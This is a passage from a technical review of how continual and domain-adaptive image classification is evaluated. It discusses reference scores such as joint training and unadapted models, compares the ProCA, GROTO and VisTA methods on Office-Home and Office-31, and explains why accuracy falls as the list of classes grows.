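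Lin and colleagues likewise tested their settings by final accuracy on sequences for which they report results. As a precaution, they reported every method's accuracy after the last pass through the data instead of picking the pass with the best score. They also recommended a low threshold for deciding which classes are present, even though a higher one sometimes gave better final accuracy, because a high threshold could exclude classes that were present.

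A setting tuned on one sequence can also fail on another. *STABLE* tests a simpler version of its method that pulls the weights towards their previous values with constant strength. On a 50-task sequence from ImageNet-A, a set of hard-to-classify photographs, final average accuracy ranged from 1.29% to 56.38% across six strengths. The strength that scored best there reached only 38.84% on the 100 tasks of ImageNet-R, compared with 73.12% for the full method. The two sequences differ in images and length, so the result does not show which difference caused the failure. A strength tuned on ImageNet-R might also have scored higher on it.

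The full method calculates its main setting, the limit on how far the weights may move, from the size of the weight updates during the first task, and keeps it for the rest of the sequence instead of tuning it this way. A user could do the same, since the calculation needs nothing from later tasks. Choosing settings by final accuracy on the target images requires labels, which unsupervised adaptation is supposed to do without, so a user could not do it in real use.

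## Lower and upper reference scores for average accuracy

A final average accuracy of 60% may be excellent on one task sequence and poor on another, so papers usually report reference scores beside it. The low reference score comes from naive fine-tuning, and the high one comes from either joint training on the data of all tasks at once or training a separate model for each task. Researchers often call these the lower and upper bounds, although methods regularly score outside that range.

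### What the references should show

Naive fine-tuning uses the same network, data and task order as the method under test, so its score should show how much forgetting there is to prevent. Joint training removes the sequence and should show how well the network does when it has nothing to forget. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* gives recent scores for both. Its continual methods work online, meaning that they pass over each task's data only once:

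| Sequence | Tasks | What changes | Naive fine-tuning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 20 | Classes | 3.7% | 49.7% |
| Split MiniImageNet | 20 | Classes | 3.4% | 51.9% |
| CORe50-NC | 9 | Classes | 7.7% | 51.7% |
| CORe50-NI | 8 | Lighting, background and similar conditions | 14.0% | 51.7% |

A model that scored 74% on the last task of Split CIFAR-100 and 0% on the other 19 would also average 3.7%. The best continual method in the paper reached 39.9% on this sequence, using a memory of 10,000 old images, a fifth of the training data. Joint training scored about ten points higher, but the joint model made 70 passes over the data, so forgetting may not explain the whole difference.

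A method can have lower average accuracy than naive fine-tuning if it prevents forgetting by learning less. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Domain Drift in Online Continual Learning*, also divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks. Naive fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 40.4% and lost an average of 27 points on old tasks. MER, a replay method, lost only 3 points but had an average accuracy of 37.3%.

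Training a separate model on each task shows how well a model learns that task without interference from the others. Lao and colleagues use the resulting score as an upper limit, whereas van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias treat it as a minimum standard when the task is known. It is an upper limit only if tasks can't help each other. On rotated digits, where the tasks are closely related, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's continual method scored far higher than their separate networks, although those networks were also much smaller.

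*Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) gives the usual argument for joint training as an upper bound. Joint training uses strictly more information than any continual method because it has the data of every task at once. A learner with all the data could copy a continual method by ignoring the old data at each stage, so the best possible use of all the data cannot do worse. But an ordinary training run on shuffled data may fall well short of that best use. The paper studies linear regression and considers only problems that joint training solves efficiently.

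### The gap between the references is not all forgetting

A large gap between joint training and naive fine-tuning can come mostly from differences in how well the models learned the tasks in the first place. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) gives an example on Split AWA, a sequence of 20 tasks with five animal classes each. Both models made a single pass over the data and were told the task at test time. Joint training averaged 64.8% and naive fine-tuning 30.3%, but the naive model lost an average of only 4 points on old tasks. By the identity that splits average accuracy into learning and forgetting, forgetting can account for at most 4 of the 34.5 points between them. The rest of the gap arose because the naive model never learned most tasks nearly as well as the joint model did.

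Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, propose a further cause, which is that a sequential model never sees the data of different tasks together. They add two references between naive fine-tuning and ordinary joint training. Incremental joint training adds each new task's data to all the old data and continues training the same network. The ensemble instead trains on one task at a time, saves a copy of the backbone after each, and combines the features of all the copies at the end, so it can't lose any features it has learned. Writing $A$ for the accuracy of each, the full gap splits into three parts:

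$$A_{joint}-A_{naive} = (A_{joint}-A_{inc}) + (A_{inc}-A_{ens}) + (A_{ens}-A_{naive})$$

Hess and colleagues attribute the first part to the network's declining ability to learn after repeated training, the second to not training on the tasks' data together, and the third to forgetting. They measure each accuracy by freezing the network's features and training a new output layer on them with data from all tasks, which removes any bias towards recent classes.

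In one experiment with handwritten digits, the first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in noisy images. The final test was to tell odd digits from even ones in noisy images, which required knowledge from both tasks. The ensemble did better than naive fine-tuning, and incremental joint training did better still, even though the ensemble had forgotten nothing. Only joint training encouraged the networks to learn features for odd and even digits that also worked on noisy images.

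Hess and colleagues found the same order when they randomly split ordinary image datasets into four parts, so that later parts added no new classes or image styles. The ensemble is an imperfect stand-in for a single network that forgets nothing, because such a network could also use new data to improve its old features. Hess and colleagues tested this effect and found it minor. If they are right, a method that learns every task well and forgets nothing could still score below joint training.

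A frozen backbone avoids the problem because its features don't depend on the task sequence. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, describe KLDA, a method that trains no weights. It uses a pretrained model only to extract features, then classifies them from stored class statistics, such as class averages, which are the same whether computed task by task or all at once. They report that KLDA matches the accuracy of fine-tuning the same pretrained model on all classes together, for both text and images. They conclude that class-incremental learning is ready for practical use, which assumes that the pretrained features are rich enough for whatever new classes arrive.

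### The method of Lao and colleagues

The Office experiments of 2020 use all three references, and the proposed method beats joint training on one dataset and separate training on the other. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder turns source and target images into features, using a code for the current task as an extra input. Training makes the features of the two domains as alike as possible.
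2. A generator learns to produce features like those of the current task.
3. When the next task begins, the generator produces features for the earlier tasks, which keep their old labels.
4. One classifier trains on the generated features together with features from the new images, so it practises old and new classes at the same time.

When a method replays generated features instead of images, those features imitate what the encoder produced during the earlier task. If the encoder has changed since then, a real image of a mug no longer produces the features the classifier was trained on. Saving the earlier encoders solves this, but requires choosing the right one for each test image. Momeni and Liu also note that generators trained on a sequence of tasks are themselves prone to forgetting.

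The baselines are versions of the method with parts removed. They help to show what the parts contribute, but not how the method compares with different approaches to forgetting. These are the average accuracies on the class sequences:

| | Office-Home, 13 tasks | Office-31, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 6.5% | 12.7% |
| Best baseline without replay | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| Joint training | 68.1% | 88.9% |
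| Full method | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| Separate training per task | 84.5% | 83.0% |

The naive score on Office-Home is what total forgetting predicts. If the model does as well on the last task as separate training does on the average task, and gets everything else wrong, its average is

$$\frac{84.5}{13} = 6.5$$

On Office-31 the same calculation gives $83.0/5 = 16.6$, about four points above the actual score of 12.7%. The actual score would fit total forgetting if accuracy on the last task was about 64%, so that task may have been harder than average. It has seven classes, and the others have six.

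The naive scores are so low that beating them means little. The best baseline without replay is a much harder standard. The full method beat it by 16.9 points on Office-Home but by only 3.9 on Office-31.

### Why the method beat joint training on Office-Home

The joint scores are the average accuracies that *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (2019) reports for its own method. That method adapts a model from one domain to another with all the classes present, and has no task sequence. It trains two classifiers on the same features and adjusts the features so that the classifiers agree on both the source and the target images.

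Papers often report different scores because they use different networks. The 2019 paper fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on both datasets, while Lao and colleagues used the same backbone on Office-Home but a different one on Office-31. The backbone could therefore explain some of the 4.0 points by which their method trailed joint training on Office-31, but not the 13.6 points by which it beat joint training on Office-Home.

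A better explanation is that the task sequence gives the model information that joint training lacks. In joint adaptation, an unlabelled image could show any of 65 objects. In the sequence, the target images arrive in groups of five classes, and the labelled source images for the same task show which five, so each unlabelled image must show one of those five objects. Joint training does not have strictly more information here, because merging the tasks discards the grouping.

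Knowing which task an image belongs to could raise accuracy a lot. The jointly trained model misclassified 31.9% of the images. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 64 classes, 60 of every 64 would name a class from a different task, and knowing the task would rule them out. Real errors are less evenly spread, and a model that avoids one wrong answer may choose another, but correcting 43% of the errors would be enough to raise accuracy from 68.1% to 81.7%.

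This explains why adaptation is easier within a task, but not why the final classifier, which has learned all 65 classes, scores only 2.8 points below separate models that each choose among five. A class-incremental model normally loses much more accuracy as the number of possible answers grows. The saved encoders may prevent this loss, because choosing an encoder for a test image can identify its task and so rule out the other 60 classes.

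The task sizes, the task code and the origin of the joint scores are documented. Their effect on the accuracies is inferred, but it can be checked using the paper's domain sequences.

### Sequences that change the domain

In the domain sequences, all 65 classes are present throughout, so grouping by class is no longer an advantage. Each source domain is paired with the other three as targets, so the four sources together cover the same 12 pairs as the joint average of 68.1%. Lao and colleagues report these averages:

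| Order of the target domains | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 18.6% | 60.2% |
| Hard to easy | 25.2% | 59.5% |

With replay, the method scores 8 to 9 points below 68.1%. It scores above the reference when the target images arrive five classes at a time and below it when they arrive all together, as expected if the grouping made the difference. The comparison is imperfect because Lao and colleagues restart the classifier for every new domain in these experiments.

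If a model trained without replay gets nothing right on the first two domains, its average accuracy over three should be a third of its accuracy on the last. When the order runs from easy to hard, the last target is clip art, or artistic images if clip art is the source. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* reports accuracies of 54.9%, 53.6%, 60.2% and 60.0% for these four source-target pairs. Their mean is 57.2%, so the predicted average is 19.1%. The same calculation for the opposite order gives 25.8%. Both predictions are within about half a point of the reported scores, so the six-point difference between the two orders comes from the difficulty of the last domain.

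Such complete failure on the earlier domains is odd, because the new classifier trains on labelled images of all 65 objects, and a network with no adaptation still averages 46.1% on unfamiliar domains, according to the 2019 paper. Old test images probably pass through the encoder saved for their own domain, which produces features that the restarted classifier can't classify correctly. If so, the model does receive each image's domain during testing. Alternatively, each domain may have its own set of output labels, so the newest classifier can never output the label that counts as correct for an older domain.

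### Why the method beat separate training on Office-31

On Office-31, the full method scored 1.9 points above separate training. Chance is one possible reason. Even if all six sequences had the largest standard deviation that Lao and colleagues found over three runs, 3.1 points, and separate training varied as much, the standard error of the difference would be

$$3.1\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{18}} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}$$

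A difference of 1.9 points could arise by chance under that assumption. But if 3.1 was the largest deviation, most of the sequences must have had smaller ones, which would make a chance difference of that size less likely.

The other possible reason is that tasks help each other. A separate model for six DSLR classes has only about 96 images from that domain, so features learned on other office objects may well help. Office-Home tasks have more images per class, which leaves less to gain from other tasks, and 13 tasks give the model more opportunities to forget. This would explain why the method scores higher than separate training on only one dataset. Confirming it would require comparing the method's accuracy on each task just after learning with that of the separate model for the same task.

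### What the mixed sequence adds

When classes and domains changed together, the model's accuracy on the first task was 84.0%, 4.8 points below the 88.8% reference from separate training. Its average accuracy over all tasks was 67.2%, 15.3 points below the reference of 82.5%, so the average gap on the remaining tasks must have been more than 15 points.

Forgetting alone is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the model retained the first task fairly well even though that task had the most time to be forgotten. More likely, the model learned the later tasks badly in the first place, since each required it to match a new pair of domains while also training on generated features from older pairs. Some later tasks may also have been easier to forget than the first. The diagonal of the accuracy table would help separate poor initial learning from forgetting. Without it, the 15.3 points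 can only be read as the total accuracy lost by learning the tasks in sequence, not as forgetting alone.

### Joint scores that other methods beat

Lyu and colleagues list joint training as the upper bound in all their experiments. On Split CUB, which divides photographs of 200 bird species into 20 tasks, joint training scored 65.60%. Their own method scored 85.71%, and eight of the methods they compared it with also scored higher than joint training. They suggest this happened because the bird classes are closely connected. They also write that joint training was best on the other datasets, but in their Split CIFAR results three methods scored higher than joint training's 68.30%, with their own the highest at 72.47%.

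The age of the reference is a better explanation. The joint scores on all four of their datasets match those in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* from six years earlier, and *Multi-Domain Multi-Task Rehearsal for Lifelong Learning* (2020) had already reused the same four numbers. The 2018 joint model made one pass through the shuffled data in batches of ten. Split CUB has 300 training images per task, so the model received at most 600 updates. Replay methods also make one pass through new images, but they train on stored images repeatedly, so they can get more training out of the same data than the joint model did.

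The reference also depended on details of the network. In the 2018 paper, a different output layer that used descriptions of the birds, such as beak shape, raised the joint score on Split CUB from 65.6% to 73.8% without any new images. Several later methods achieved higher scores.

Joint training can do worse than continual training even with the same number of passes. Wu, Tran and colleagues (*Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, 2022) trained a backbone without labels by making it produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture. Each of the five tasks used one kind of alteration, such as cropping, flipping or added noise. To protect against forgetting, the continual model had to keep its new features informative enough to predict its old ones. The researchers then froze the features and measured their quality by training a simple classifier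 on them.

On CIFAR-10, joint training on all five alterations gave 50.55%, while continual training gave between 52.24% and 60.90%, depending on the task order. Training on cropping alone gave 53.60%, so leaving out the other four tasks would have raised the joint model's score. The joint training data contained all the necessary information, but mixing conflicting tasks made training on it less effective. These tasks are unusual because they all contain the same pictures, and Wu, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that joint training scores highest in most standard experiments.

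In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labels, *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls joint training a "soft upper bound" and similarly reports that one continual method beat its own jointly trained version on high-dimensional problems.

### Conditions for a true upper bound

An upper reference needs at least the same information as the method under test, including any grouping of the unlabelled images, any task code at test time and any pretraining. Both models must also use the same test images and the same list of possible answers. Choosing among five classes is easier than choosing among 65, so the score of a separate model that chooses among five can be a ceiling without being a realistic target for a model that chooses among 65.

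The reference also needs the same backbone and output layer as the method, and enough training to use its information well. Giving both the same number of passes over the data is fair when comparing training compute. For an upper bound, the joint model should train until more passes stop helping, with settings tuned at least as carefully as the method's. Where tasks conflict, the researcher should also try training on fewer of them. The result is still an estimate of the bound, so a lead smaller than the error of the comparison doesn't show that a method has passed it.

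Replay that keeps all past data in memory is a practical reference that comes close to meeting these conditions. Momeni and Liu point out that it is equivalent to joint training. For the method of Lao and colleagues, this would mean replacing the generated features with features from all the real images of earlier tasks, while keeping the encoders, the task codes and the five-class groups. The difference in average accuracy between the two versions would measure how much accuracy the method loses by using generated features instead of real ones.

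## Comparing continual methods with a model that is never updated

Unlike joint training and naive fine-tuning, an unadapted model involves no training on the task sequence, so it can't forget anything during the sequence. This makes it a useful reference whenever a model can attempt every task before the sequence starts. That is possible in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, where only the unlabelled target images arrive in groups. Lin and colleagues train the unadapted model on the labelled source images of all the classes, then test it on the target images without further training.

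Let $u_j$ be its accuracy on the target images of task $j$, and $U$ the mean of $u_j$ over all tasks. Subtracting $U$ from both sides of the identity for final average accuracy gives

$$A_T-U=(LA-U)+\frac{T-1}{T}\,BWT$$

The first term is the accuracy gained on each task by the end of training on it. The second is the effect of later training. If a method ends with lower accuracy than the unadapted model, the user would have done better not to update the model. The loss may not be due to forgetting, because a method can also lower accuracy on a task while training on it, in which case $LA$ is already below $U$.

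### How ProCA adapts to each group of classes

ProCA, the method of Lin and colleagues, starts from the source-trained model and repeats four steps for each new group of target images:

1. **Detect the classes.** ProCA rescales the summed class probabilities, $s_k=\sum_i p_k(x_i)$, so that the lowest total is 0 and the highest is 1. It keeps the classes that reach 0.15.
2. **Label the images provisionally.** For each detected class, ProCA averages the features of the target images, giving more weight to images that probably belong to the class. Each image then gets the label of the closest average.
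3. **Store examples.** ProCA chooses the ten images it stores per class so that their average features are close to those of the whole class, and saves the model's predicted probabilities with them. If a class gets a higher total in a later group, new images replace the stored ones.
4. **Train the model.** The model trains on source images with their true labels and on target images with their provisional labels. An alignment loss pulls the features of each stored image towards the source average for its class and away from those of other classes. A distillation loss trains the model to keep reproducing the stored probabilities.

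The distillation loss on the $N$ stored images is

$$L_{dis}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k h_{ik}\log p_k(x_i)$$

where $h_{ik}$ is the stored probability of class $k$ for image $i$, and $p_k(x_i)$ is the current one. This loss protects old classes directly. Alignment mainly addresses the difference between the domains, but it also covers the stored images of old classes.

On Office-31, allowing only the detected classes raised the accuracy of provisional labels from 74.1% to 80.9%. The unadapted model was 77.5% accurate, so the labels were more accurate than that model only with the restriction. As in the comparison with joint training, the grouping of the target images rules out many wrong answers, and the unadapted model is never given this information.

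The full ProCA method reached 82.1% on Office-31. Removing both the alignment and distillation losses lowered this to 79.4%, still about two points above the unadapted model. Adding back distillation alone gave 81.2%, and alignment alone 80.8%.

### Falling below the unadapted model with and without forgetting

Lin and colleagues compared ProCA with several earlier methods, all using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. DANN trains the features so that a second network can't distinguish source images from target images. PADA and BA³US are for targets that contain only some of the source classes, but they need all the target images at once. CIDA, which Kundu and colleagues had tried on Office-31, includes some protection against forgetting.

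Besides final accuracy, Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on the first ten classes after every step. This is the first column of the accuracy table, and any fall in it is a direct sign of forgetting. These are the Office-Home results, averaged over all 12 source-target pairs:

| Method | Final accuracy, all classes | First ten classes, after step 1 | First ten classes, after step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
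| Unadapted ResNet-50 | 60.9% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| DANN | 40.5% | 43.5% | 47.4% |
| PADA | 37.1% | 62.3% | 31.4% |
| BA³US | 44.6% | 67.1% | 63.2% |
| CIDA | 47.5% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| ProCA | 68.9% | 70.7% | 68.3% |

Only ProCA beat the unadapted model. It gained 9.9 points on the first ten classes and later lost 2.4 of them. (The paper prints 86.0% as ProCA's average over the six steps on Office-Home, but the six accuracies lie between 68.2% and 70.2%, and their mean is 69.1%.)

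PADA clearly forgets. It was slightly more accurate than the unadapted model on the first ten classes, then lost half its accuracy on them. PADA weights each source class by the total probability the model assigns to it across the current target images. When the next group of classes arrives, the earlier classes get little weight, so training does less to preserve accuracy on them.

The same thing happened on Office-31. PADA's accuracy on the classes seen so far was 87.5% after the first step, 69.9% after the second and 57.4% after the third. The unadapted model went from 85.7% to 81.8% to 77.5%, because it found the later classes harder. PADA therefore started 1.8 points ahead and finished 20.1 points behind. On the first ten classes alone, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 43.0%, averaged over five of the six source-target pairs. (For the sixth pair, DSLR to webcam, the paper repeats PADA's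 results for Amazon to webcam.)

DANN's low score on Office-Home has a different cause. A better explanation than forgetting is that DANN tries to match source images of 65 classes to target images of only ten, which damages the features from the start. Lin and colleagues suggest that alignment alone biases a model towards the current classes and makes it forget the earlier ones. But DANN was already 17 points below the unadapted model after the first step, when there was no earlier target group to forget, and its accuracy on the first ten classes then rose slightly.

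BA³US finished 16 points below the unadapted model overall, yet slightly above it on the first ten classes. Its accuracy after the second step helps to explain this. With only two groups, the overall accuracy and the accuracy on the first group determine the accuracy on the second, if the groups are about equal in size:

| After step 2 on Office-Home | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted ResNet-50 | 61% | about 60% |
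| PADA | 35% | about 64% |
| BA³US | 67% | about 53% |

PADA learned the second group and forgot the first. BA³US kept its accuracy on the first group but was worse than the unadapted model on the second, even just after training on it. Its final accuracy was low largely because it adapted badly to later classes. CIDA is similar, with a large overall deficit but only a small loss on the first ten classes.

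Accuracy on the first classes can also show forgetting that has little effect on the final average. Lin and colleagues varied the number of stored images per class while adapting from Caltech-256 to ImageNet. With one stored image per class instead of 40, final accuracy was 2.1 points lower, at 81.4%, but accuracy on the first ten classes was 8.2 points lower, at 65.8%. Those ten classes were one of eight groups, so the 8.2-point difference lowered the final average by only about one point.

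This check still covers only one group. It can also miss some forgetting, because the model keeps training on labelled source images of the first classes, and improvements from that training can offset what it loses.

### GROTO adapts without the source images

ProCA needs access to the source images throughout the sequence, which may be impossible if they are private. *Multi-Granularity Class Prototype Topology Distillation for Class-Incremental Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with a method called GROTO, which keeps only the source-trained network and the average source features of each class. GROTO still stores ten target images per class for replay.

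GROTO detects classes by summing the predicted probabilities, as ProCA does, and by measuring how similar the target images are to each source average. A class counts as present if it scores above the mean on either measure. This makes GROTO less likely to miss a class and therefore mislabel all of that class's images.

To label the target images, GROTO first selects reliable ones, which either lie close to the centre of their predicted class or have confident predictions that hardly change when the image is cropped or recoloured. Each remaining image gets the label of the reference points it is closest to. GROTO also keeps the output weights of the target model arranged like those of the source model, which learned all the classes together. This is meant to stop new classes from taking over regions of feature space that belong to old ones.

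Deng and colleagues report 93.0% accuracy on Office-31 and 82.5% on Office-Home. On Office-31, class detection and replay raised accuracy from the unadapted model's 79.8% to 88.4%. Better provisional labels raised it to 92.0%, and preserving the arrangement of the output weights raised it to 93.0%.

GROTO scored 82.5% on Office-Home using a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. When Deng and colleagues reran ProCA with the same backbone, it scored 81.2%, so GROTO led by 1.3 points, which is a good result for a method that had no source images. ProCA's original score of 68.9% is not a fair comparison because it used ResNet-50, and the vision transformer scored 70.3% without any adaptation.

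Mi and colleagues also reran ProCA with a ViT-B/16 on the same groups of Office-Home classes and got only 74.1%. The two ProCA runs differ by 7.1 points, more than five times GROTO's lead over ProCA. Different pretrained weights or training settings could explain the gap, but its size makes it risky to compare GROTO's score with scores from the other paper.

The transformer's unadapted score on Office-31 may also be too low. Webcam and DSLR photographs look much alike, and the unadapted ResNet-50 scored 96.9% from DSLR to webcam and 99.6% from webcam to DSLR. The transformer scored only 83.1% and 87.4%. Both source domains are small, so the transformer may not have trained well on them. If it had matched ResNet-50 on these two pairs, its average would have been 84.1% instead of 79.8%, and ProCA's gain over it in Deng and colleagues' experiments would have been 4.8 points instead of 9.1.

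### VisTA learns prompts for a frozen CLIP

VisTA, the method of Mi and colleagues, uses CLIP, the model trained to match images with text. To classify an image, CLIP compares the features $z$ from its image encoder with its text encoder's features $w_k$ for each class, taken from a phrase such as "a photo of a mug":

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(w_k,z)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(w_c,z)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities are concentrated on the closest match. CLIP can classify images this way without any training on the specific classes, which is called zero-shot classification.

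VisTA freezes both encoders and replaces the fixed phrase with learned vectors called prompts. For Office-Home, it learns eight prompts per domain and pairs each with a point in image-feature space. For every image, it selects the five prompts whose points are closest and puts them in front of each class name. The prompts are not tied to particular classes, so classes that arrive later can use the same ones. In the examples Mi and colleagues show, different prompts respond to an animal's head, its body or the background.

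VisTA trains the source prompts on the true labels and the target prompts on CLIP's own confident predictions, without storing old images. To connect the domains, it looks for source and target prompts that respond to the same part of an image and trains them to give similar class probabilities.

Mi and colleagues compared VisTA with ProCA and with PLDCA, a 2024 extension of ProCA that adds further alignment between domains. They also tested CoOp, which learns prompts from the labelled source images and never trains on the target. The following Office-Home results include GROTO from the separate experiments of Deng and colleagues:

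| Method | Same backbone, unadapted | Final accuracy | First ten classes, after step 1 | First ten classes, after step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCA, ViT | 70.3% | 74.1% | 73.9% | 71.6% |
| PLDCA, ViT | 70.3% | 76.6% | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| GROTO, ViT | 70.3% | 82.5% | 84.7% | 79.5% |
| CoOp, CLIP | 82.4% (zero-shot) | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| VisTA, CLIP | 82.4% (zero-shot) | 85.3% | 80.3% | 81.3% |

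PLDCA beat ProCA by 2.5 points in final accuracy but ended 4 points below it on the first ten classes. PLDCA's accuracy on all the classes seen so far rose from 70.8% to 76.6% over the six steps, even as it forgot the first ten. VisTA gained a point on the first ten classes, so it shows no sign of net forgetting on them.

Deng and colleagues also compare GROTO with other methods on the first ten classes, but their figures for CIDA cover all the classes seen so far. From Amazon to DSLR, for example, they show CIDA's accuracy falling from 90.3% to 70.4%. Lin and colleagues report that its accuracy on the first ten classes fell only from 89.4% to 86.5%.

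### How much comes from the backbone

VisTA's final accuracy on Office-Home was 11.2 points above ProCA's in the same paper. Zero-shot CLIP was already 8.3 points above ProCA, so adaptation accounts for only the remaining 2.9. The choice of CLIP model mattered at least as much as VisTA did:

| CLIP model | Zero-shot, Office-Home | With VisTA |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.4% | 85.3% |
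| ViT-B/16, OpenCLIP version | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 87.0% | 89.5% |

The larger ViT-L/14 without adaptation beat ViT-B/16 with VisTA. Switching to the OpenCLIP version of ViT-B/16, which was pretrained on a different set of images and captions, also helped slightly more than adding VisTA. Still, VisTA improved all four models, so its benefit doesn't depend on one weak backbone.

Mi and colleagues tested five other prompt-learning methods on the Office-Home sequence. Three of them, including PGA at only 70.5%, ended with lower scores than zero-shot CLIP.

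On Office-31, nearly all of VisTA's 12-point gain over zero-shot CLIP could have come from the labelled source images. Zero-shot CLIP scored 77.4%, compared with 88.0% for ProCA, 88.7% for PLDCA and 89.4% for VisTA. CoOp reached 89.1% without training on any target images, so the target sequence may have added as little as 0.3 points to VisTA's score.

One likely reason is that CLIP has no information about how this dataset uses its class names. The words "phone" and "mobile phone" don't show which pictures belong to which class, but labelled examples from another domain do. CoOp is therefore the appropriate unadapted reference for VisTA, because it also learned from the source labels. Comparing VisTA with zero-shot CLIP measures the total benefit of source and target training.

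Without source images during adaptation, VisTA reached 88.9% on Office-31 and 84.7% on Office-Home. GROTO scored lower on Office-Home but higher on Office-31, at 93.0%, so the backbone alone doesn't determine accuracy. The two sets of results come from different papers, so comparing them carries the risks that the two ProCA runs illustrate.

Researchers still use both datasets, but often with all the classes present at once. *VT-DUDA* (2026), which still uses a ResNet-50 for them, and *COSMO* (2026) do this, so their scores don't measure forgetting of earlier classes. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) includes a source-only model to separate the effect of source training from that of adaptation. It also keeps the target test images out of training, a precaution that would improve the class-sequence experiments. *Source-Free Cross-Domain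 Continual Learning* (2025) does use task sequences, dividing both datasets as Lao and colleagues did, and adapts without the source images.

### Whether pretraining had already taught the classes

Zero-shot CLIP's 82.4% accuracy on Office-Home shows that it had learned to recognise most of the objects during pretraining, before the first task. It also handled most image styles well, with accuracy of 89.8% on real-world photographs, 89.0% on product pictures and 82.9% on artistic images, but only 67.8% on clip art. CLIP's training data may have included some of the test pictures, in which case these scores would overestimate its accuracy on new images.

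VisTA added between 1.5 and 4.5 points in each domain, with the largest gain on clip art. Because these gains are small, the final average of 85.3% is a poor measure of what the system learned from the sequence, though it is a fair measure of how well the finished system labels these images. The average also provides little evidence about forgetting, because the frozen encoders hold most of the relevant knowledge and later tasks can't change them.

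The ResNet-50 experiments have the same problem in a milder form, since ImageNet includes many everyday objects. In Lin and colleagues' sequence from Caltech-256 to ImageNet, however, all 84 target classes are ImageNet classes, which the backbone had already learned to distinguish during pretraining on labelled ImageNet images. The target labels were missing only during adaptation. ProCA's final accuracy of about 83%, compared with about 72% for the unadapted model, shows that it made good use of the pretrained features, but not that it can learn unfamiliar classes from unlabelled images.

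Subtracting the unadapted score removes much of this head start, but it also makes gains harder to compare, because a stronger backbone leaves fewer errors to correct. On Office-Home, ProCA gained 8.0 points with ResNet-50, removing about 20% of the unadapted model's errors, while VisTA gained 2.9 points, removing about 16% of zero-shot CLIP's errors. The two methods are much closer by this measure than in points gained, although the errors CLIP still makes may be harder to correct.

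A more informative test would report the unadapted model's accuracy on each class and look separately at the classes it recognises badly. On those classes, high accuracy just after training would show that the continually trained model had learned from the sequence, and a later fall would show that it had forgotten.

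## Accuracy that falls because the problem grows

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the unadapted model's accuracy on the first ten Office-Home classes was the same at the start and the end, because it chose among the same list of classes throughout. In a class-incremental test the list grows, and accuracy on the first task can then fall even if the model has forgotten nothing. The argument has two premises:

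1. When the experimenter first measures accuracy on task 1, the model chooses among the classes of that task only. At the end it chooses among the classes of every task. In Lao and colleagues' Office-Home sequence, the list grows from 5 classes to 65.
2. Choosing among more classes is harder for any model.

If both are true, part of the drop down the first column of the accuracy table is not forgetting.

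Suppose an experimenter runs three tasks of five classes each, and after each task trains a new model from scratch on all the data so far. Accuracy on task 1 is 0.95 when there are 5 classes to choose from, 0.80 when there are 10 and 0.70 when there are 15. The ordinary forgetting measure, best past accuracy minus final accuracy, gives 0.25 for this task. But each model started from random weights and trained on every image of task 1, so it had no earlier learning to forget.

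For this reason, the survey *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares methods by average accuracy rather than by forgetting. Average accuracy also falls as the number of classes grows, but readers need not treat it as a measure of forgetting.

### More options lower accuracy, but not by a fixed amount

The second premise holds for a model that stays the same because a classifier picks the option with the highest score. Adding options doesn't change the old scores, so on an old image it can turn a right answer into a wrong one but never the reverse. Training the model again on the longer list changes its scores, and the premise is then only usually true.

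Zheng (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, derives how accuracy depends on the number of classes. For a given image, let $u$ be the probability that a randomly drawn wrong class scores lower than the right one. With $k$ classes there are $k-1$ wrong ones, and the right class has to beat them all, so the expected accuracy is

$$A(k)=E\left[u^{k-1}\right]$$

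If $u$ is 0.99 for every image, accuracy is 96% with 5 classes and 53% with 65. If $u$ is 1 for four fifths of the images and 0.9 for the rest, accuracy falls only from 93% to 80%. The size of the drop therefore depends on the classifier and the images as well as the number of classes, which *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) also notes.

The formula assumes that the classes are a random sample and that the model learns each class's score separately. A nearest-mean classifier on a frozen backbone roughly meets these assumptions, but a network that trains its backbone on all the classes does not, because new classes can improve the features it uses for old ones.

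On CIFAR-100, the longer list of classes seems to outweigh any such improvement. Masana and colleagues report 80.7% accuracy for a ResNet-32 that had learned its first ten classes. With the same network type, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues got 66.8% on all 100 classes when they kept every old image. The figures come from different papers, and only the second covers all the classes, but a 14-point gap is hard to explain without the longer list. On Office-Home, the reference scores were 84.5% for separate five-class models and 68.1% for joint training on 65 classes.

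Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues retrained a model from scratch after each of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and its accuracy on old tasks rose by an average of 6.7 points. This may not be a counterexample, because their forward transfer scores of exactly 10% suggest that the test offered only the ten classes of each image's own task. If so, the number of choices never grew, and the model benefited from more training data.

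### Keeping the list of options constant

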